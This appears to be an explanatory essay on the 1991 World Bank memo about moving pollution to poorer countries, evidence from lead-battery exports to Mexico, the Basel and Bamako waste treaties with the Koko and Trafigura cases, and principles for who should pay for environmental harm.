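The section on "dirty" industries, which the newsletter Left Business Observer reprinted, raises the question of whether the Bank should encourage more of them to move to less-developed countries, and gives three reasons for doing so.

In one argument, the cost of pollution that damages health is the wages people lose through illness or death. By this measure, the same pollution costs least where wages are lowest, and the memo calls the economic logic of dumping toxic waste there "impeccable".

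Another argument is that the first small amounts of pollution probably do little damage, while each further amount does more. Moving some pollution from Los Angeles to a thinly populated African country would then reduce the total damage. The memo describes such countries as "vastly under-polluted" and presents it as unfortunate that power stations and traffic cannot move and that solid waste costs so much to ship.

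The memo's third reason is that people care more about a clean environment as they grow richer. It says a one-in-a-million change in the risk of prostate cancer matters more where men live long enough to get it than where 200 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five. It adds that much of the concern about factory smoke is over how the air looks.

It ends by claiming that the moral and social objections to these proposals would work about as well against every Bank proposal to free up trade.

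The Brazilian newspaper Jornal do Brasil reported the memo on 2 February 1992, and The Economist printed it that week under the title "Let them eat pollution", according to Global Policy Forum. Green Left's *World Bank official* said the leak was especially embarrassing because the Bank was about to play a prominent part in a UN environment conference in Brazil.

Summers told The Harvard Crimson that he had been ironic, and that he did not favour judging the value of a life by what a person will earn. When senators considering him for a senior Treasury post asked about the memo in March 1993, he told them that his office had drafted it to clarify "the strict economic logic", that he had not reviewed it adequately, and that no sane person favoured dumping toxic waste near where anybody lives (the Senate Finance Committee's *Nomination of Lawrence H. Summers* (1993)).

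Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) identifies the memo's author as Lant Pritchett, a young economist who worked for Summers. Pritchett said he was criticising a draft Bank report that claimed free trade would necessarily benefit the environment in developing countries. In a seven-page memo he added, as an "ironic aside", that if dumping pollution on poor countries raised the world's welfare, the Bank should endorse it. Someone then put the memo's heading on that passage alone, and it reached the press as a one-page proposal.

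These accounts differ on how much of the memo was irony and how much was logic, but the Bank was not planning to export pollution in any of them. That is a good defence of Summers and Pritchett, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Jane Perkins, president of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, made this point at the hearing. She accepted that Summers had recanted, but thought the principles behind the memo were "alive and well" at the Bank.

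### The argument step by step

The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson set out the reasoning in an essay in *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman, 2007). In slightly simpler words, it runs as follows:

1. There is some payment at which all rational, well-informed people, in rich and poor countries alike, would prefer to move pollution from a rich country to a poor one.
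2. Whatever rational, well-informed people prefer makes them better off.
3. Moving the pollution and making the payment therefore makes everyone better off.
4. One should adopt policies that make people better off.
5. One should therefore move the pollution and make the payment.

The argument needs moral premises, since steps 2 and 4 are claims about what is good for people and what one ought to do. But the memo presents its three reasons as economics and lists "moral reasons" among the objections.

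Suppose a smelter in a rich town shortens its neighbours' working lives by a total of 100 years for every year it runs. People there earn $50,000 a year, so by the memo's measure the damage is $5 million. In a poor town where people earn $2,000 a year, the same loss of working life comes to $200,000. Moving the work and shipping the metal back would cost the rich town $800,000 a year. The table shows what each town gains or loses a year under different payments.

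| | Rich town | Poor town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter moves, payment of $1 million | +$3.2 million | +$800,000 | +$4 million |
| Smelter moves, payment of $210,000 | +$3.99 million | +$10,000 | +$4 million |
| Smelter moves, no payment | +$4.2 million | −$200,000 | +$4 million |

The case for the trade is strong if the poor town actually receives the $1 million. If a clinic there could save a year of working life for every $2,000, the money would save 500 years, five times the 100 that the smelter takes. Saving lives costs less in poor countries, so money can do more good there than in the town that sent it.

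*Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, by Jay Johnson, Gary Pecquet and Leon Taylor (2007), is the fullest defence of the memo. They complain that critics read the memo as a plan to dump waste on poor people without their consent, when its logic is that of any voluntary trade. Cancer caused 6 per cent of American deaths in 1900 and nearly 30 per cent in 2000, largely because fewer people were dying young of other things. In poor countries the main causes of early death were malnutrition, dirty water and bad sanitation. They ask whether a nearly starving person would take a better-paid job that exposed them to pollution risks. Many people would, and it is hard to see what right someone with enough to eat has to stop them.

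### Possible gains and actual ones

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by people's own preferences. The first two rows of the table are Pareto improvements. The third is only a potential Pareto improvement, meaning the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the weaker test in 1939. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's tariffs on corn, which cost landlords money but made bread cheaper. He argued that economists could recommend repeal because the country could have compensated the landlords, and that whether it should do so was a political question. *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (Hausman and McPherson, 2006) notes that sending pollution to a poor country and paying nothing would apparently pass this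 test too. A cost-benefit analysis could therefore favour moving the pollution even if the poor town never gets a clinic in return.

A common defence of the weaker test is that, over many policies, most people will win more often than they lose. This is plausible inside a country that taxes the winners and spends some of the money on everyone. It is much less plausible between countries, because no government taxes the rich town on behalf of the poor one, and the low wages that attract one smelter will also attract others.

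### Batteries sent to Mexico

The best-documented case of pollution moving in this way involves lead-acid batteries, the kind that start most cars. Recyclers melt them down for their lead, some of which escapes into the air. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Because of treaty limits on the waste trade, Mexico was in effect the only poorer country American companies could send the batteries to.

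Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that lead levels near American plants fell by about 44 per cent where they had been above the new limit, compared with places already below it. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008 and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials) at Mexican recycling plants grew by 62 per cent between 2003 and 2008 and by 243 per cent in the next five years. In comparable metal industries it grew by 78 per cent and then fell by 2 per cent over the same periods.

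The researchers then compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. Before 2009, 9.5 per cent of babies weighed less than 2.5 kg at birth. After the American rule changed, that share rose by 2 percentage points more near the plants than farther out. The whole effect came from babies born in hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly treat people outside the social security system. The share in those hospitals had been 12.8 per cent, and it rose by 4.8 points more near the plants. There was no clear effect among babies born in private or other public hospitals.

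This is strong evidence, because the rule change was sudden and had nothing to do with Mexican mothers, and because the two groups of mothers lived close together and often used the same hospitals. But nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the researchers could not show directly that it rose around the plants. They also did not find a reliable effect on premature births. The increase in low birthweight is large compared with the effects found in most earlier studies of pollution, though lead is unusually toxic and these mothers were unusually vulnerable.

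Several steps of the efficiency argument failed here. Recycling companies earned more, but they bought the batteries from other companies, and the mothers were not party to the sale. Some families may have gained work from the busier plants, but any such gains did not prevent the rise in underweight babies. The neighbours also could not weigh the risk, as the argument requires, because they had no measurements of how much lead they were breathing.

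The gains are also less simple than in the two-town example. People living near the affected American plants were poorer, and more likely to be Hispanic, than those near other plants that emitted lead. They probably benefited from the cleaner air, although Tanaka and colleagues did not measure their health. The rule seems to have helped one disadvantaged group partly at the expense of another. Cutting emissions at the American plants could also have helped the first group without moving the work. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new limit at 14 American plants at $9.6 million a year, or about $690,000 each.

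It is uncertain how often this happens. The World Bank's main report for 2020 concluded that strict rules had not led to large relocations to countries with weaker ones. Battery recycling may be a special case, because batteries and lead are easy to ship, while many dirty industries are expensive to move. This one well-documented exception shows that strict rules can export pollution, but not that most of them do.

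Where dirty production does move, the prices that guide it may also be distorted. Shapiro (2020), in *The Environmental Bias of Trade Policy*, found that most countries put lower tariffs and other trade barriers on dirty goods than on clean ones. The study measures dirtiness by carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output, so it is not direct evidence about lead or toxic waste. But it weakens the assumption that trade in dirty goods simply reflects production costs in each place.

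### What agreeing proves

Suppose the payment does reach the exposed people and they understand the risk. In the example, any payment between $200,000 and $4.2 million leaves both towns better off. If a hundred poor towns want the smelter, they will underbid one another until one accepts $210,000. That town gains $10,000 and the rich town gains almost $4 million. The poor town's agreement shows that it prefers the smelter and the money to having neither, but not that the price is fair.

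Hausman and McPherson object that such a deal may exploit the poverty of poor countries, for which rich countries are often partly responsible. They add that moving wealth to poor countries might do more good than moving pollution there. Turning down the smelter, though, will not make anyone send wealth instead. That is a good reason to let a poor town accept the smelter, just as some American towns accept payments to host a landfill, but a poor reason for the World Bank to encourage the move, because the Bank exists to finance things like clinics and could pay for one without the smelter.

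They also dispute the premise that people are always better off with what they prefer. People can want things that harm them, as many smokers do. Limiting the claim to rational, well-informed people makes it more plausible, but few real communities fit that description. The premise also leaves out people who make no choice, such as a smelter worker's child who grows up beside the smelter.

### Whose losses count for less

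Measuring damage by lost earnings produces strange results. In the example, a year of life lost in the poor town counts for one twenty-fifth of a year lost in the rich one. Even if the smelter ran there without filters and did more harm, moving it would still come out ahead until it took 2,100 years of working life each year instead of 100. The measure also gives no value to the lives of retired people or those who work unpaid at home.

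Economists more often measure harm by willingness to pay, which is the most people would pay to avoid it. This is a better measure because it covers pain and worry as well as lost wages. There is also a good argument for letting it vary with income. If a government made a poor village spend as much as a rich city on avoiding small risks, the villagers might reasonably complain that they would rather have had food or schools. In this case the villagers both pay for the protection and benefit from it, so their own willingness to pay is the right guide.

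The smelter is different because one group receives the benefit and another bears the harm. Adding up willingness to pay then gives the rich town's losses more weight, partly because it has more money. Under the principle of equal concern, the poor town's 100 years would count in full. The trade could still go ahead if the payment saved more life than the smelter took, but nobody could justify it without a payment. Hausman and McPherson note that economists making a serious proposal would usually not value lives differently by income. They ask why anyone should trust market values on other harms if those values are a bad guide to who should risk death.

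### Clean air and long lives

The argument that added pollution does less damage in clean air is better than the argument from earnings, and many environmental justice campaigners rely on the same idea. It also underlies New Jersey's permit law and Judge Gunther's ruling on Kettleman City. But it has nothing to do with wages, so it would justify moving a plant to a wealthy part of Norway as readily as to a poor part of Africa, if both were equally clean and thinly populated.

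The argument also depends on the pollutant. American health officials have identified no safe level of lead in children's blood, so one can't assume that the first small amounts do little harm. At the 1993 hearing, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan criticised the memo for treating pollution as if it had no long-term effects. Lead stays in the soil, so a place that is "under-polluted" today may not be after twenty years of smelting.

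*Trade, spatial separation, and the environment* (Copeland and Taylor, 1999) uses a simple model to support a narrower version of the argument. In the model, factory smoke lowers farm output, so two identical countries can both gain if one specialises in factories and the other in farming. The gain is assured only if the world spends a large share of its income on factory goods. Poverty plays no part in the model, because the countries start out the same.

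Poor people do care less about some kinds of pollution. A family without clean water has more urgent problems than a hazy view. But prostate cancer is a convenient example for the argument because it mostly kills old men. Lead does much of its damage before birth and in early childhood, and the Mexican babies were harmed at the start of their lives. A country where many children already die young has less reason to accept that risk.

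### Does the objection rule out all trade?

The memo's last claim, that the objections to trade in pollution could also be used against the Bank's proposals for freer trade, is harder to dismiss. Opening a country to imports also hurts people who never agreed to it, such as workers whose factory closes, and governments often fail to compensate them. Someone who accepts free trade despite those losses needs a different reason to reject trade in pollution. The newsletter that reprinted the memo accepted the comparison but concluded instead that the Bank's other proposals deserve the same suspicion.

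Money can in principle make up for lost wages, and a laid-off worker may find another job, but no payment restores a child's health after lead poisoning. Kaldor wrote in a footnote that losses other than money count, and that a policy passes the test only if the gains are large enough to cover them too. A free trader can therefore oppose sending lead to Mexican neighbourhoods without opposing imports of Mexican shirts. But the same objection applies to a shirt factory that poisons its neighbours' water, even if people buy and sell the shirts willingly.

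## Hazardous waste exports and the Basel Convention

The economic case for sending pollution to a poor country depends on people there knowing the risk and agreeing to take it. In the 1980s, waste traders often met neither condition. Richer countries were tightening their own waste rules, and little international law stopped companies from shipping waste somewhere cheaper. Governments responded by negotiating the Basel Convention of 1989.

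### The Khian Sea and Koko

In 1986 the cargo ship Khian Sea left Philadelphia with thousands of tons of ash from the city's garbage incinerators. The contractor had already failed to get the ash into landfills in West Virginia and South Carolina, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Garbage Barge (Khian Sea)*. The ship's first destination refused the cargo, and so did one country after another over two years (Müller 2023, *The Voyage of the Khian Sea and the Global Waste Trade*).

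The cargo's description changed from "incinerator ash" to "general cargo" to "bulk construction material". When the ship reached Gonaïves, Haiti, on 31 December 1987, its papers listed "top soil fertilizer", according to The Seattle Times' *Garbage ash that nobody wanted* (2000). Two brothers of a colonel in the Presidential Guard had signed a contract to take it. After activists protested, the Haitian government ordered the crew to reload the ash, but they left 4,000 tons on the beach. The captain later testified that the crew had dumped ash in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Two of the ship's operators went to jail for lying to a grand jury, not for the dumping.

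In May 1988 Nigerian authorities found more than 2,000 drums of toxic waste from Italy in the fishing village of Koko. According to Down To Earth's *Strange ailments have besieged a town of Nigeria*, an Italian businessman had declared the waste as building materials and was paying a local man, Sunday Nana, $50 a month to store it behind his house. Some early reports called it nuclear waste, but later accounts list industrial chemicals, including PCBs, which were also the contaminant in Warren County. The drums leaked into the soil and groundwater, and several villagers became seriously ill.

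Nigeria seized an Italian ship and withdrew its ambassador, and Italy agreed to take the drums back, but Italian ports refused them. The Environment & Society Portal describes a strike of more than a month in Manfredonia, a town that a petrochemical company had already contaminated with arsenic. Residents there, like those of Kettleman City, objected to another environmental burden. The second of the two ships did not find a port until April 1989.

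### How the treaty works

The Basel Convention took effect in 1992 and now binds 191 parties, including the European Union. It covers waste that has certain contents or origins and is dangerous, for instance poisonous or flammable, as well as any waste that the exporting, importing or transit country's law treats as hazardous. It also covers "other wastes", which originally meant household garbage and the ash from burning it. It excludes waste from the normal running of ships and radioactive waste that other international rules control.

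Its central rule is prior informed consent, which means that a hazard may be sent somewhere only after the receiving authority has been told the facts and has agreed in writing. The treaty text, in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, sets out the procedure:

1. The exporting country notifies the importing country and every transit country in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice must explain the shipment's effects on health and the environment.
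2. The importing country replies in writing. It can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information.
3. A transit country can also refuse. It may choose in advance not to require written consent, and in that case the shipment can go ahead if it has not replied within 60 days.
4. The exporting country lets the waste leave only after it has confirmation of the written consent and of a contract that commits the disposer to sound management.
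5. Everyone who takes charge of the waste signs a document that travels with it, and the disposer reports its arrival and, later, its disposal.

If a lawful shipment cannot be completed as the contract requires, and nobody finds another safe way to dispose of it within 90 days, the exporting country must make sure that the exporter takes it back.

A shipment is illegal traffic if a country concerned was not notified or did not consent, if someone obtained consent by fraud, if the waste differs materially from its documents, or if someone dumps it in breach of the treaty. When the exporter or producer is at fault, the exporting country has 30 days to get the waste returned, or to dispose of it properly if return is impracticable. The drums at Koko would have been illegal traffic because their declaration was false. The treaty would still not bind the United States or Haiti, the two ends of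 the Khian Sea's voyage, because both have signed it but never ratified it.

These rules require consent, but even with consent, an exporting country must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will be mismanaged. It cannot pass this responsibility to the importing country. In practice, its officials would have to know how a plant in another country operates.

### Why African states wanted a ban

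Many developing countries had wanted the treaty to forbid rich countries from sending them any hazardous waste. The negotiators worked by consensus, and the United States and some other developed countries blocked every version of a ban. The African countries walked out and refused to sign, according to Basel Action Network's *Country Status*. The network, which campaigns against the waste trade, argues in *Ban Amendment* that a treaty without a ban served more to "legitimize" the trade than to stop it.

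African governments had reasons to distrust prior informed consent, which relied on an official's signature. *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping*, a 1989 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that corrupt port officials had helped the Koko shipments through and that some indebted governments had accepted drums of waste for large fees. Guinea-Bissau had agreed to take 12 million tons of toxic waste before it cancelled the contract early in 1988, and that contract could have been lawful under prior informed consent.

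In January 1991 African states adopted the Bamako Convention, which bans all imports of hazardous waste into Africa and makes them a crime, but allows regulated trade within the continent. It also covers radioactive waste and products that other countries have banned for health or environmental reasons. It took effect in 1998. The UN Environment Programme reported that a later conference of the convention's members called such imports "a crime against humanity".

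The Bamako Convention has strict rules but is weak in practice. Only 28 countries had ratified it by April 2026. Nigeria, where the drums at Koko lay, had not, and neither had Ghana or Kenya. According to Kiilu's *Somalia pushes for stronger chemical safety through Bamako Convention Ratification* (2026), Somalia was close to joining in January. The members had held only three conferences, the last in February 2020. GAIA's *Why Africa's Own Treaty May Be the Key* argues that the convention needs steady funding.

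### The Ban Amendment

The campaign for a worldwide ban continued inside the Basel Convention. In 1994 its parties decided by consensus that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, should stop exporting hazardous waste to all other countries. Opponents argued that this decision was not binding, so in 1995 the parties adopted it again as an amendment to the treaty. The Ban Amendment prohibits OECD members, EU members and Liechtenstein from sending hazardous waste to any other country for disposal or recycling, even if the importing government consents.

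The ban took another 24 years to enter into force, partly because of an ambiguity in the treaty. An amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of "the Parties who accepted them", and governments disagreed about which parties to count. On the "fixed time" reading, the ban needed ratification by 66 of the 87 countries and organizations that were parties in 1995. On the "current time" reading, it needed ratification by three-quarters of the current parties, which in 2019 would have been 141 of 187.

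The parties settled on the fixed-time reading in 2011, after Indonesia and Switzerland led talks on the dispute. Croatia supplied the 66th ratification in September 2019, and the ban took effect that December, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). By then 97 countries had ratified, but those that had joined the treaty after 1995 did not count towards the 66. The total had reached 104 by April 2026, but the other reading would require 144, so the ban would still not be in force.

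The ban binds only exporting countries that have accepted it. Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have not, so they may still export hazardous waste to poorer countries that consent. The ban's list of countries is also a crude measure of who needs protection. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994, so the ban would not have stopped the shipments of American car batteries that appear to have harmed babies there, even if the United States had ratified both the convention and the ban.

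### Plastic, electronics and the missing members

In 2019 the parties extended prior informed consent to most plastic waste that is mixed, dirty or hard to recycle. In 2022 they extended it to all electronic waste, hazardous or not, starting in January 2025. The Ban Amendment still applies only to hazardous waste.

The United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor estimated that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022. About 5.1 million tonnes crossed a border, including about 3.3 million tonnes that went from high-income countries to poorer ones without documents or controls. Estimates of undocumented trade are rough, and these cover the period before the new rules, but they suggest that most cross-border trade was already avoiding the treaty's procedures.

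One reason is that an exporter can describe broken computers as second-hand goods, which do not count as waste. Guidelines for telling the two apart were still in pilot testing in June 2026, when governments met in Geneva to prepare for the next full conference, in Panama in April 2027. *Summary of the 15th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Ripley, 2026) reports that Malaysia announced a ban on all imports of electronic waste.

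The delegates also discussed faults in the consent procedure. African countries wanted clarity on what counts as a failure to reply and when silence can mean consent. Mexico asked for an online tool to keep officials' contact details up to date, and Mali wanted electronic tracking instead of paper documents. The delegates asked for a revised list of options. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United States and others blocked detailed talks on preventing plastic waste, and the delegates agreed only to compile a list of existing activities.

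The United States took part in that dispute although it is not a party to the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out. Parties may not trade the wastes it covers with a non-party unless they have a separate agreement that is no less environmentally sound. A poor country that is a party therefore breaks the treaty if it accepts American electronic waste without such an agreement, but the United States does not, so the importing country has to enforce the rule alone.

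The treaty also does not provide compensation when a shipment causes harm. The parties adopted a protocol on liability in 1999, but it needs 20 ratifications to take effect and has 12, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage*. None of the ten European countries that signed it has ratified it.

### Abidjan, 2006

The Probo Koala, a ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura, reached Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, on 19 August 2006 with 528 cubic metres of toxic waste. The waste came from cleaning low-grade fuel with caustic soda on board. The crew had tried to unload it in Amsterdam but took it back after the contractor there sharply raised its price. In Abidjan, a newly formed local company, Tommy, took the waste for much less and dumped it around the city at sites that could not treat chemical waste.

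Thousands of people went to health centres that day with headaches, vomiting, rashes and nosebleeds. About 100,000 eventually sought treatment, according to *Trafigura Clients* by Leigh Day, the London law firm that represented many of them. Ivorian authorities attributed 17 deaths to the fumes. Trafigura has denied that the waste could have killed anyone, but Ivorian courts accepted the evidence for seven deaths.

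Three sources record the main payments by Trafigura and its associates: the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Ligue Ivoirienne des Droits de l'Homme and Others v. Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch Probo Koala toxic waste cases finally settled out of court*.

| Year | Payment | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
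| 2007 | 95 billion CFA francs, about $198 million | Ivorian state, with 73 billion for damage to the state and victims and 22 billion for the clean-up |
| 2009 | £30 million | 29,614 victims who had sued in London |
| 2010 | €1 million fine for illegal export and concealing what the waste was | Dutch state |
| 2012 | €300,000 for earnings from the export, and €67,000 to end the case against a director | Dutch state |
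| 2012 | 50 million CFA francs, about €76,000 | Families of seven people who died |

The London settlement came to about £1,000 a person. In 2011 Amnesty International's *Côte d'Ivoire* reported that some of the money had been misappropriated and that thousands of people were still waiting to be paid. An Ivorian court sentenced the head of Tommy to 20 years in prison and a shipping agent to five, and acquitted the state's officials.

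In the 2007 agreement, the government permanently gave up its claims against the companies, and three executives left jail the next day. Leigh Day says that nobody consulted the victims. An Ivorian appeal court later relied on the agreement to clear the companies of liability, until the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2012.

In 2023 the African Court ruled that Côte d'Ivoire had violated its people's rights, including those to life and health, and ordered a compensation fund. One judge, Blaise Tchikaya, dissented and attributed the damage to Trafigura instead (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Blaise Tchikaya*, 2023). In July 2026 UN experts said that thousands of victims still had no compensation or effective remedy (JURIST, *UN experts say victims of Trafigura's toxic waste disposal await justice*, 2026).

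The dumping is poor evidence for choosing between a consent rule and a ban, because the export was already illegal under Dutch law. Trafigura had described the waste as slops, the ordinary washings of a ship's tanks, which fall under different rules. Dutch officials could have prevented the disaster by checking the waste before the ship sailed. The treaty gave the victims no way to claim compensation.

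### Is a government's consent enough?

Supporters of consent may argue that poor countries can judge their own interests. A country may have a good recycling plant and want the metal in imported scrap. The Ban Amendment applies regardless of a plant's quality, so Germany can export hazardous scrap to a badly run smelter in Mexico but not to a well-run one in India.

Developing countries asked for the ban on hazardous waste exports, which weakens the charge that it is paternalistic. A government that refuses waste on its own may lose the fee to a neighbour, just as poor towns competing for a smelter would underbid one another. A shared ban removes that pressure, but it also applies to waste going to countries that never accepted the ban, such as India.

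A harder question is whether a government can consent for the people who will live beside the waste. Governments routinely approve factories without asking every neighbour, and requiring everyone's agreement would block nearly every project. A government has some claim to consent on the neighbours' behalf if they know about the decision, can challenge it and share in the benefits. Residents of Koko and Gonaïves had no such chance. Kettleman City's residents could sue, but they saw little of the benefit. Future residents cannot consent, and some of these chemicals will outlast the government that accepted them.

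Both rules also fail when someone lies about the cargo. The economists Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson compared trade in waste before and after countries ratified the convention and the ban, and reported in 2014 that they had found almost no evidence that either reduced it. The ban was not yet in force, though many countries were already applying it. A ban is probably easier to enforce than a consent system, because customs officers need only identify the waste. Under a consent system, someone must also check the plant and the official who approved it.

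A ban is the better rule for waste with no value to the importer, such as the drums at Koko. Usually the only reason to ship such waste to a poorer country is that disposal costs less there, often because there are fewer safeguards. For scrap that an importing country wants, judging the plant makes more sense than judging the country. A 2024 EU regulation moves in this direction by providing for independent audits of plants abroad that receive European waste.

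Used lead-acid batteries are the most difficult case because their lead is both valuable and poisonous. The neighbours of Mexico's recycling plants and their government cannot give informed consent until someone systematically measures the lead in the air around the plants.

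## Who should pay for environmental harm

The members of the Basel Convention have never brought their protocol on liability into force, so people harmed by exported waste have had to sue or hope that their government negotiates well. People living near any leak of waste face a similar difficulty. Companies sometimes pay a town before they build, but once the harm has happened, the neighbours bear the loss unless someone pays to repair it. Three common reasons for charging someone are that they caused the harm, that they gained from it, or that they can best afford the remedy.

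### Three reasons to pay

Under the polluter pays principle, whoever caused the harm pays for it, usually in proportion to their share. It began as a narrower rule about trade. The OECD (1972) adopted guidelines under which companies would pay for the pollution controls their governments required, without subsidies that distorted trade. A factory had to buy its own filters, but the guidelines did not make it pay for damage from the smoke that still got through. A later OECD report uses the term "extended" principle for the version in which polluters pay for all the damage.

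Principle 16 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* states that "the polluter should, in principle, bear the cost of pollution". But it asks national authorities only to "endeavour" to promote this approach, with regard to the public interest and without distorting trade. The declaration is not a treaty, so a polluter's victims cannot sue under it.

The beneficiary pays principle charges people who gained from the harm, even if they neither caused it nor asked for the gain. Butt, in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, defends it for gains from wrongdoing. Page (2012), in *Give it up for climate change*, argues that the states that benefited most from the activities causing climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. Page calls the best version of this idea "unjust enrichment", which is also the legal term for cases such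 as keeping money someone paid you by mistake.

The ability to pay principle charges those with the most resources, whoever caused the harm. The philosopher Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, gives an example of three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, who each contribute a third of their income. The poorest pays only $300 but is left with $600, less than the $750 a year needed to survive. Shue concludes that richer parties should normally pay at a higher rate, and that nobody should ask people without enough for a decent life to make sacrifices.

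### One contaminated site

Suppose that from 1955 to 1975 a metal-plating company poured used solvent into a pit behind its factory, which was lawful at the time. Years later the solvent reached a town's wells. Cleaning the soil and groundwater will cost $30 million, about the average for clean-ups the EPA started in the 1990s, according to *The Liability Scheme*, a guide by the law firm Wiggin and Dana. Piping in clean water will cost $4 million and compensating people who fell ill will cost $6 million, bringing the total to $40 million.

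Safe disposal would have cost the company $20 million. Its customers received $12 million of that saving through lower prices. Its owners, who have since died, took $5 million. The company then went bankrupt with $2 million left, and a successor bought the business for $3 million less than it was worth. The successor now makes $100 million a year. The state government, which takes in $1.9 billion a year, had no part in this.

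The table shows who would pay under each principle, in millions of dollars.

| | Old company | Successor | Buyers | Government | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Beneficiary pays | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 25 |
| Ability to pay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Mixed rule | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 0 |

Under polluter pays, the right party owes the whole bill but cannot pay it. Beneficiary pays raises more but still leaves a large gap, partly because the owners are dead and partly because the damage cost twice what the dumping saved. The ability to pay row divides the bill in proportion to yearly income, on the assumption that the buyers are ordinary households with little to spare. This covers the whole bill, but state taxpayers, including the people with the contaminated wells, pay nearly all of it. It also gives the next company no reason to be careful.

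The mixed rule applies the principles in order. The polluter pays what it can, then living beneficiaries give up their gains, and finally the successor and the government split the remaining $23 million by income. If ability to pay came first, that principle would cover the whole bill and the others would never apply.

Collecting the buyers' $12 million would be the hardest part in practice. If there were 400,000 of them, each would owe $30, and finding each one might cost more than that. A tax on metal plating would be much easier to collect, but it would fall on today's buyers instead.

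The government's share also depends on what its officials knew. If inspectors had found the leaking pit and ignored it, the government would have helped cause the harm, and taxpayers could no longer object to paying on the grounds that the government had no part in it.

### Polluters who did not know

The company could object that in 1955 it had no reason to expect the solvent to reach anyone's well. The owners of 19th-century coal-burning factories could say the same about climate change. Shue answers that people who could not have foreseen a harm don't deserve punishment, such as double or triple damages, but are still responsible for repairing it. If I broke something and expected you to clean it up, I would be treating you as my servant.

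In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) thinks it is unfair to hold people fully liable for harm they could not have foreseen. He imagines someone who steps on a spot on the ground and, with no way of knowing it, harms people on the other side of the world. Making the walker pay for all the harm seems wrong, but if the walker profited from the step, it seems fair to ask for the profit. Caney therefore thinks people who were excusably ignorant should pay, but no more than they gained.

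For the plating company, this limit would cut the debt from $40 million to the $8 million that it did not pass on to customers. That is fairer to someone who gained little. But it leaves the victims with the rest of the loss, even though they were just as ignorant and gained nothing, so the limit is fair only if someone else covers the difference.

Ignorance also fails to excuse many of the emissions that cause climate change. Caney reports that some writers date the end of this excuse to the mid-1980s and others to 1990. Caney also reports that half of the carbon released by burning fossil fuels and making cement between 1751 and the mid-2000s came after the mid-1970s. Emissions have remained high since the mid-2000s.

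### Dead polluters and unwanted gains

Caney uses the term "the Remainder" for climate harm that the polluter pays principle cannot or should not assign to anyone. It includes harm from earlier generations' emissions, from natural changes in the climate, and from the emissions that poor people need for a decent life. Shue argues that people alive today are connected to earlier generations' emissions. A child born in Belgium in 1975 got better medical care, schooling and income than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised. This is a good argument, but it rests on who benefited, since the Belgian child did not cause any of the earlier emissions.

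The main objection is that nobody asked for these benefits. Butt recalls that the philosopher David Hume refused to pay a contractor who had repaired his house without his consent. If such bills were valid, tradesmen could repair any house in Edinburgh without asking and charge the owner.

Butt answers with a different case. Your neighbour leaves £1,000 for a gardener to clip her hedge into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy of hers swaps the instructions and the gardener clips your hedge instead. You had already written to the same gardener offering £1,000 for exactly this, but forgot to post the letter. Butt thinks you should give your neighbour the money, though audiences divide sharply over the example. Unlike Hume's contractor, your neighbour was not trying to force a sale on anyone. Butt argues that it is inconsistent to condemn a wrong and then refuse to help undo it, when helping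 would leave you no worse off than if the wrong had never happened. Butt leaves open the separate question of whether the state may force you to pay.

In *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, Huseby (2015) argues that the whole beneficiary-pays principle is implausible and that we should reject it. In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby reply to Huseby, Caney and other critics and conclude that the principle is worth developing.

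The most serious objection Barry and Kirby consider is the non-identity problem. Without the Industrial Revolution, different people would have met and had different children, so nobody alive today would have existed. On this view, past industry cannot have made any living person better off than they would otherwise have been. Barry and Kirby reply that the objection does not apply to gains people receive during their own lives, such as cheap energy. They also argue that someone can benefit by being put in a good state, such as comfort or health, even if they are no better off than in some alternative history.

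Their best argument for a separate principle concerns a law firm that unfairly denies promotion to women. Some men get better jobs as a result, without having done anything wrong. If those men should give something up, it seems they owe it to those women and not just to anyone who has had bad luck. Ability to pay cannot explain this, because it ignores where the money came from.

At the contaminated site, the principle is most convincing for the successor, which still has its $3 million gain, a large and easily measured sum. It is much less convincing for someone who paid a little less for a set of taps in 1968 without knowing why.

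### Paying without having done wrong

Taxpayers might object to paying for harm that was not their fault. Caney replies that if the rich don't pay for the Remainder, either the poor must pay or the victims must live with the harm, and neither group caused it. Innocence alone therefore can't excuse anyone, and the rich can pay with the least sacrifice.

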